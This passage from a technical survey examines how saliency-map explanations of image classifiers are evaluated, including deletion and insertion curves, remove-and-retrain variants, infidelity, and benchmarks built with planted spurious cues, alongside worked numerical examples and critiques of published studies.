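4. Repeat with ten draws of random colours, and average over 5,040 images.

They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve:

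$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A larger AOPC is better. LRP had the largest AOPC on ImageNet and on two collections of scene photographs, and the deconvolutional network came second. On one of the scene collections, the gradient did worse than a random order.

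Some of these researchers had developed LRP, but the gradient's poor result is easy to explain without assuming they were biased towards it. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and replacing pixels with random colours is a large change. Samek and colleagues made a similar point. They also found that AOPC rose as a network trained on CIFAR-10 became more accurate, so it depends on the network as well as the map. This means AOPC values are comparable only between maps of the same network.

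### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised a simpler version in *RISE*. Their deletion test sets pixels to zero from most to least important until none are left, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. Their insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

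Suppose an image has only four patches. The probability is 0.9 at the start, and removing the patches in the map's order takes it to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area is the average height of the four segments of the curve:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9+0.4}{2}+\frac{0.4+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

If a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its area is 0.55. Both curves start with the whole image and end with an empty one, so only the order in which patches are removed can make their areas differ. The sizes of the scores don't affect the area, so a map that gives the patches 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 gets the same area as one that gives them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22.

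For the insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas, because pixels added to a plain one can form an oval, which the network may mistake for a balloon. Blurring small regions leaves too much evidence for the deletion test, so they used a constant value there, since "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". That aim is awkward for a test of explanations, because black pixels can fool a network by creating a misleading shape as well as by hiding evidence.

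The two tests also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, probably because a spread-out map restores supporting evidence from several places early on. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50 compared with 0.28 for DeepLIFT. On deletion, DeepLIFT tied for first with 0.014 and RISE scored 0.044, but neither result shows that one of the maps is wrong.

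Studies also differ in how much of the image they remove. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most go through all the pixels but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. The first few steps matter most to a reader who will only look at the brightest patch, but the area under the full curve gives those steps little weight.

### Removing parts together or separately

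Each step in a deletion test builds on the earlier ones, so the curve doesn't show what each patch does alone. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, studied a network that estimates heart rate from videos of faces, and used a measure called SaCo that avoids this. It sorts the pixels into equal groups by saliency and masks each group separately. For every pair of groups, it checks whether masking the more salient one changes the output more. With $s(G)$ as a group's mean saliency,

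$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}, \qquad w_{ij} = \pm\big(s(G_i) - s(G_j)\big)$$

where the sign is positive if the pair is in the right order and negative if it is reversed. Take three groups with saliency 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose that masking them changes the output by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The last two are in the wrong order, so $F = (0.3 + 0.5 - 0.2)/1.0 = 0.6$. The maximum is 1.

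SaCo has the opposite weakness to a deletion curve. For the face that a network can recognise from either eye, masking one eye at a time has no effect, so highlighting the eyes doesn't improve a map's SaCo score. It does improve the map's deletion score. If the image has two eye patches and two background patches, removing both eyes first takes the output from 1 to 0 after two steps, and the area under the curve is 0.375. Removing a background patch after the first eye and before the second raises the area to 0.625, which is a worse score.

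### Removing pixels and retraining

Photographs with black squares or patches of random colour are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the network's training data. The class score may therefore fall because the removed pixels mattered or because the network handles such unfamiliar images badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that had scored 76.68% on clean images scored 0.5% on these. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way scored 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the information needed, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

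Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds the retraining in:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. For each version, train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

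Lower accuracy after the highlighted pixels are removed indicates a better map. The controls were a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. Testing 18 methods on three datasets (ImageNet, birds and food) required 540 altered datasets.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking or the edge detector, and often did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve on these methods. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. If the gradient at a pixel is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives that pixel 0 and the other two give it 9.

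The signs of the pixel scores probably explain part of the base methods' failure. Ranking pixels by signed score puts strongly negative ones last, even though the network depends on them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the base maps without averaging, the maps became slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad improved much more, so signs can't be the whole explanation.

### What retraining can hide

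The retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how the two can come apart. Each example has 16 features, and feature $i$ is

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

The ROAR paper tests its method on synthetic data with 16 features, where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Each feature combines $z$, weighted by $a_i$, with shared noise $\eta$, weighted by $d_i$, and its own noise $\epsilon_i$. The weights are fixed, and only the first four $a_i$ are nonzero, so only four features carry the signal. The experiment used a deliberately bad ranking that put the other 12 features first. Without retraining, removing those features quickly ruined a linear model's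 accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, and the paper concludes that ROAR correctly exposed the ranking as bad.

I think this is correct about the data but not about the model. The trained model did depend on the 12 features, because they contain the shared noise $\eta$ and a least-squares model uses them to subtract that noise from the four informative ones. After retraining, a new model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the images, which doesn't necessarily show what the original network used.

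Redundancy causes a similar failure. If a watermark appears in two corners and the original network uses only the left one, a faithful map highlights the left corner. When that corner is removed, the new network learns to use the right one, so accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed. Such a drop would show that the information was redundant, but not which copy the original network used.

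### When the mask reveals the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that the position of the removed pixels can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network learns to use the hole's position and classifies every image correctly, so ROAR gives this good map the worst possible score.

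They expressed the problem in terms of mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells one about $B$. With $C$ as the class, $M$ as the mask and $x'$ as the altered image,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information left in the pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term can offset the second only if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same reserved value, the altered image reveals the mask exactly, so the last term is zero and cannot offset the second.

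Remove and debias (ROAD) fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. With this filling, results with and without retraining were similar enough that ROAD omits retraining. This cuts computation by up to 99% and means the test again examines the original network. However, a filled-in pixel can still contain some of the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

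Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that both tests remove each pixel completely or not at all. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and that either pixel is enough to tell them apart. A map that scores the pixels 1 and 2 gets the same result as a map that scores them 2 and 1, because accuracy falls only when both pixels have been removed. GOAR shifts the whole image against the map, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make it look natural again. This accounts for the sizes of the scores, but the result then depends on a second model. Park and colleagues also object that ROAR's results change with the coordinates used to describe the images. That matters less for heatmaps, because their readers want to know about pixels.

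### A preference for blurry maps

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested whether this difference alone could explain a good score. They removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same area from photographs of birds, without using the network to choose what to remove. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

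| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A randomly placed rectangle contains no information about what the network used, but it scores far better as an explanation on ROAR than scattered pixels do. This is because neighbouring pixels are so similar that the picture stays recognisable when scattered ones are removed. The finding that gradient maps do worse than a random ranking is therefore less damaging than it sounds, since the two may differ in how their selected pixels clump together.

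Song and colleagues then blurred real maps before running the tests. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels doesn't eliminate the advantage of blurred maps, probably because a single missing pixel with intact neighbours is easier to reconstruct than a missing block.

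They prove that blurring can't add information about the network to a map, and conclude that a better score isn't necessarily evidence of a more informative map. The conclusion is right, but the blurring experiment supports it less strongly than the rectangles do. Smoothing a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding information, so some of the blurred maps may have deserved their better scores.

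### Black patches in breast scans

With a transformer, one can also remove a patch of an image by blocking it from the attention computation, without putting anything in its place.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared this with ordinary replacement on breast MRI scans, using a transformer that classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5% and computed the area under the deletion curve for each replacement, giving the three classes equal weight.

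| Order of removal | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Blocked from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to make the map specific to a class.)

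When the patches are blocked from attention, Grad-CAM's area is 0.336, much better than the 0.512 of a random order, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. With black patches, the areas are 0.347 and 0.355 and the intervals overlap, so that result alone would suggest that Grad-CAM's maps reveal almost nothing about this network.

The areas in the black column are all close to one third. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every scan, the average over the classes would be one third, because the probabilities sum to 1. The black patches therefore seem to have ruined the predictions almost immediately, wherever they were. "Black" here meant ten standard deviations below the average brightness, which never occurs in the test scans. Even filling the patches with each scan's minimum brightness, a value the network had seen before, clearly separated Grad-CAM from random.

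In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two of the six methods in every column, and HiResCAM was always last. HiResCAM's low ranking doesn't contradict its guarantee, which doesn't cover a network like this one. Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of gradient attention rollout on insertion but slightly behind on deletion over the first 30% of patches. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings of methods depend strongly on the replacement. The replacement mainly determined whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one.

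They also found that part of Grad-CAM's lead over plain attention maps comes from being given the class to explain. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of last-layer attention. A comparison between a class-specific map and one that ignores the class therefore partly reflects this extra information.

The network was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans. This doesn't invalidate the test, because a faithful map has to show what a network used even when the network is wrong. But the study covers only one task and one network, and the methods could rank differently on a better network.

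### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Convolutional networks have no attention computation from which to remove a patch. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, May 2026) proposes a way of replacing pixels that also works for them. The method, adversarial information masking, makes an adversarial copy of the image by changing every pixel slightly in directions that increase the network's error. The changes are large enough that the network's accuracy on the complete copies falls to about chance. The test then swaps pixels from the copy into the original in the order the saliency map ranks them, which leaves no blacked-out areas in the image.

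The next table gives their results for photographs and brain scans, averaged over three datasets and three convolutional networks. The score is the average loss of accuracy as the test removes the highest-ranked 5% to 50% of the image, divided by the loss when it removes the whole image. Higher scores are better.

| Order of removal | Set to zero | Filled from neighbours | Adversarial pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
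| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| Gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |

When zeros replace the removed pixels, Grad-CAM looks no better than a random order and worse than both gradient methods. With either of the other replacements, Grad-CAM is clearly ahead. This agrees with the MRI study's finding about crude replacement values, though the networks and most of the images were different.

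The evidence that adversarial pixels are better than filling from neighbours is weaker, since filling separates Grad-CAM from random even more widely. Hsieh and colleagues rely partly on a check that removes pixels in a random order and then in the reverse order, and they treat a near-zero gap between the two results as a sign that the replacement is unbiased. But the reverse of a random order is also random, so the expected gap is zero for any replacement, and on images setting pixels to zero passes this check as well as their method does. Their other evidence is that, with adversarial pixels, removing important pixels first and removing unimportant pixels first rank the saliency methods more similarly. Adversarial pixels gave the closest agreement in 30 of 48 settings across images, audio and brain recordings, but in only five of the nine image settings.

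The adversarial copy has biases too. The network's gradients determine how each pixel changes, so the test may favour maps that use the same gradients. Adversarial images are also unlike the training data, even though they look normal to a person.

### Infidelity

Deletion curves and their relatives mostly test the ranking of pixels. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also tests the sizes of the scores. It compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that actually occurs:

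$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input and $\Phi$ holds the map's score per unit of change. A perfect map gets 0 on this measure. Methods such as Integrated Gradients multiply by the distance from the baseline, so their scores have to be divided by that distance first.

The result depends on which changes the user samples. Take $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) again, and suppose the test sets the first input, the second input or both to zero, equally often. The output falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. The map (0.5, 0.5) predicts falls of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so its infidelity is 0.167. The best possible map is (1/3, 1/3), with an infidelity of 0.111, but neither Integrated Gradients nor SHAP would produce it. If the test always removes both inputs, every complete map has an infidelity of 0, even (17,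 −16). If the changes are tiny, the perfect map is the gradient's, (0, 0).

Choosing the changes therefore means choosing between the small-change, division and replacement questions. An infidelity score is a reasonable measure of how well a map answers the chosen question, but it is nearly meaningless without a description of the changes.

### Whether the tests agree

People who use a test to choose a saliency method hope that the winner on the test images will also win on new ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) ranked the methods separately on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Researchers often consider rankings unreliable when alpha is below 0.65. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and that version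 included an edge detector among the methods. Averaging over many images can still produce a clear winner, but the average is little help in deciding which map to trust for a particular image.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are faulty. Grad-CAM may really be more faithful on a photograph with one large object, and a gradient method on one with fine detail. High agreement wouldn't prove a test is sound either, since a test that ranked methods in alphabetical order would have an alpha of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these reliability checks, points out that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it.

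Different tests also disagree, as Binder and colleagues found when they compared removal tests with randomisation tests. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, because each makes implicit assumptions. This is a fair description of many published comparisons, but it is too pessimistic about tests whose assumptions are explicit. Although limited in scope, the MRI study's last column clearly shows how quickly this network loses confidence without the patches that each map ranks highest.

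### Choices to report

Two groups can run "the deletion test" on the same network and get opposite results, so a published score needs at least the following details:

1. **Output.** State whether the curve shows a probability, a class score or accuracy, and whether it follows the predicted class or the true one.
2. **Units.** Give the size of the pieces removed, the number per step and the point at which removal stops. If the claim is about the brightest region, report the early part of the curve separately.
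3. **Replacement.** Give the exact value after any normalisation, and repeat the test with at least one other replacement. For a transformer, one of them should be blocking patches from attention.
4. **Order.** State whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores, and run the test from the least important end as well.
5. **Controls.** Include scattered random pixels, random blocks and an edge detector. If the random order does as well as every map, suspect the replacement before rejecting the maps.
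6. **Blur.** Report how smooth each map is, as Song and colleagues recommend, and test a blurred copy of each. If blurring changes the ranking of the methods, the original ranking may be mostly about smoothness.
7. **Retraining.** State whether the scores come from the original network or from new ones, and how many new networks contributed to each score.
8. **Spread.** Report how often each method wins on individual images, along with confidence intervals for the averages.

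## Testing on models whose reasons are known

Saliency maps have exposed at least one serious fault in a classifier that was not visible in its accuracy figures. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across the image and passes the summary to a linear model. They scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a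 fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. The researchers confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

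One case where a saliency map finds a cue doesn't show how often maps work, because a cue that every map misses stays unknown. Researchers therefore plant a cue themselves so that they can also count the misses.

### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a cue to the training data so that it predicts the label.
2. Train a model on the data.
3. Check by experiment that the model uses the cue.
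4. Compute maps and compare them with the cue's known location.

The third step is easy to do badly. A model may ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly if something else in the image predicts it too. Showing the model only the cue tests whether the cue is enough for it to predict the label. Removing the cue tests whether the model needs it, and adding the cue to images of other classes tests whether it can override the rest of the image. These tests can give different results. If a network can recognise dogs either by the dog or by the bamboo behind it, the bamboo alone is enough, but a map that highlights the dog isn't necessarily wrong.

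Another option is to constrain the weights so that the network can't use part of its input, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did. This doesn't establish which of the remaining parts the network uses.

### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects at random positions into photographs of scenes. With ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination, they had 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each network used:

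| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network needs its own part of the image but not the other. A faithful map should therefore give the object much higher scores for the object network than for the scene network. Of the six saliency methods tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference.

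A second experiment varied how much the cue mattered. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forest images had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, the dog did not help identify the scene, and removing it cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's score for the dog followed this trend closely, while the other saliency methods' scores changed much less. The dog's edges stayed visible in the guided backpropagation maps for all ten networks.

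Their third test is less convincing. They altered a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a scene left all the class scores nearly unchanged, and expected a good map not to highlight it. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much higher scores in over 80% of images. But the patch may have effects that cancel out, leaving the output unchanged. If a model computes $x_1 + x_2$, changing the inputs from (0, 0) to (5, −5) leaves the output at 0, but the inputs now contribute 5 and −5, as gradient times input correctly shows. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so they would have counted this correct map as a false alarm.

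### Birds in the sky, dogs in the bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked which faults in a model a saliency map can reveal. To create one fault, they trained a network on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that contained no animal.

They used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the right answer. The first version marks the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, but VarGrad scored only 0.075 and SmoothGrad-Squared 0.063. The second version weights the background by the method's own map of the background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 on this version, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The second version partly tests whether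 a method agrees with itself, so high scores on it are weaker evidence that the maps are right.

The first version has a problem too, which Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) showed in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by training a network on the same data. Their network was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. The 97% therefore shows only that the background was enough, and the network may also have used the animals. Zhou and colleagues object similarly to Yang and Kim that a scene network can always rely on the scenery and ignore the dog. That objection is weaker, since the fall from 97% to 78% shows that the network did use the dog.

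Maps were little help in finding mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. They could still be faithful, because a network can use the same pixels to classify a dog whether it has learned to label it "dog" or "bird".

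They also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. In the faulty model's training data, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The average ratings were:

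| Map shown | Normal model | Model trained with fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. That conclusion fits the other faults, where the model often named the wrong breed, but it seems too negative for the background fault, at least with the gradient and SmoothGrad. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training data, so the predictions revealed little about the fault, and most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected. Some of them still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one.

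### An empty block that lights up

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) first used a version of remove-and-retrain, training new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on two photograph datasets, the smallest-gradient pixels gave better accuracy when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. Since retraining can't show what the original network used, they then built a dataset for which they knew what a network would use.

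Each image in BlockMNIST consists of two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions, yet the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

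Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they put the digit at the top of every image and trained new networks. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit and not the other block. For networks trained on images altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training, the maps highlighted only the digit even when its position varied.

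A small model shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input has two positions, one containing the evidence, which is +1 or −1, and the other containing 0. The model $f = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every case correctly. At (1, 0) its gradient is (1, 1), so the empty position looks as important as the one containing the evidence. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. On a simplified dataset, one of the classifiers that training can converge to has gradients of equal size in every block where evidence could appear and zero gradients in the rest.

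The gradient in the small model correctly describes the effect of small changes, because evidence in the second position would change the score. It is wrong only as an explanation of what produced the present score, for which gradient times input gives (1, 0). Multiplying by the input may not help as much on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains lines and so isn't all zeros. The check on the networks is also incomplete, because blanking that block left the predicted class unchanged but may still have changed the class score, which is what the gradient explains.

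### Leaving the model no alternative

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of competing cues by making the natural evidence useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered the images with one of the two labels, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness. If the original label survives with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

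$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With random labels, $r = 0.5$ and the limit is 50%. A network that scores 95% on 200 test images must be using the alteration, since the probability of scoring that high by luck is about $10^{-44}$.

The right answer must also include places where a cue is absent. If images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of the other have one at the bottom, a network can use only the top of the image and treat a missing watermark as evidence for the second class. A correct map for the second class then highlights the empty strip at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore include every region that any of the alterations could have changed.

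They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of the map's total score that fell in the altered region $R$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}\%(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

This share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested reached that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40% on those regions.

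Even faint speckle can lower this measure a lot. Suppose the cue covers 10% of the image, and its pixels score 5 while all the others score 1. The cue would be easy to see, but its share would be only 50/140, or 36%. A network trained on random labels may also memorise individual birds, which could affect its class scores on new photographs without improving its accuracy on them, so some of the score outside the cue region could be faithful. Even so, 69% is a poor result for the best method on a task where only one cue is useful.

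*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses 50,500 computer-generated images instead of natural photographs. They show 50 invented bird species, each with a particular combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never produces another valid species. The dataset records which pixels belong to each part, so researchers can test whether a map identifies the parts a network needs. Scoring parts is closer to how people describe birds than scoring individual pixels.

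### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

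They confirmed that a model used the cue with a spurious score. Let $j$ be the class with the cue. The score is

$$P\big(\text{model answers } j \text{ with the cue} \;\big|\; \text{model does not answer } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

This is the probability that adding the cue changes the model's answer from another class to $j$. A model counted as spurious if this probability exceeded 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They trained five models for each condition.

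The next table gives results for the hand X-rays. Each number is the SSIM between a map of an image with the cue and an ideal map that marks only the cue.

| Method | Tag, model uses it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

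The maps resemble the ideal one whether or not the model uses the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient scored higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model that used it (0.71). Guided backpropagation has the highest score for the model that uses the tags, but also for the model that ignores them, probably because it draws the edges of the lettering in both cases.

The SSIM of 0.56 doesn't prove that the tag stood out, because an ideal map of a small tag is mostly blank, and any map that is blank in the same places gets a higher SSIM. The blur result may understate how faithful the maps are. A network can detect blur from a few patches, and a map that marked only those would be faithful but would look little like one that marks the whole background.

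To simulate an unsuspected cue, the researchers compared maps from spurious and normal models on images without the cue. On the hand X-rays, where the cue was a tag, the SSIM between the maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, but the other three scores count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so those maps did differ. However, an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and maps from two normal models might differ just as much. A faithful map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so an auditor needs images that contain the cue, even without knowing what the cue is.

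The user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, again from 1 to 5. Some had a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. A control group saw only predictions. Others saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. The median ratings were:

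| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when warned. TCAV tests only for concepts that someone has already named. SmoothGrad had some effect, as its users rated the spurious model 3 and the control group rated it 4, but 3 is a neutral rating and would not stop a hospital from deploying a faulty model.

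Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to check for a visible cue that the user already suspects. They advise taking images that contain the cue and explaining the class that the cue predicts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well very different kinds of explanation do so.

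In the study of horse tags, saliency maps also revealed an unsuspected cue, though people looking at individual maps had missed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which computes maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. For horses, it separated the Fisher vector classifier's maps into four groups: one for the horse and rider, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the tag, in upright and in wide photographs. For aeroplanes, it revealed an unusual group of maps from the neural network, which had seemed sound. The researchers had padded photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use the padding, which the researchers confirmed by showing that changing it strongly affected the output.

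A person still had to work out what the group of maps had in common, and this method would also miss a cue that leaves no pattern in the maps. But grouping gives an auditor specific suspicions to test by editing images. Editing is also the safer way to settle them, since Bilodeau and colleagues showed that scores alone may not reveal how a model responds to a feature.

### Pixels that only cancel noise

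A faithful map can highlight something that has no relation to the label. Suppose the label is a signal $s$, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a model receives two inputs:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $n$ is random noise that doesn't depend on $s$. The second input alone says nothing about the label. But the best model is

$$f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

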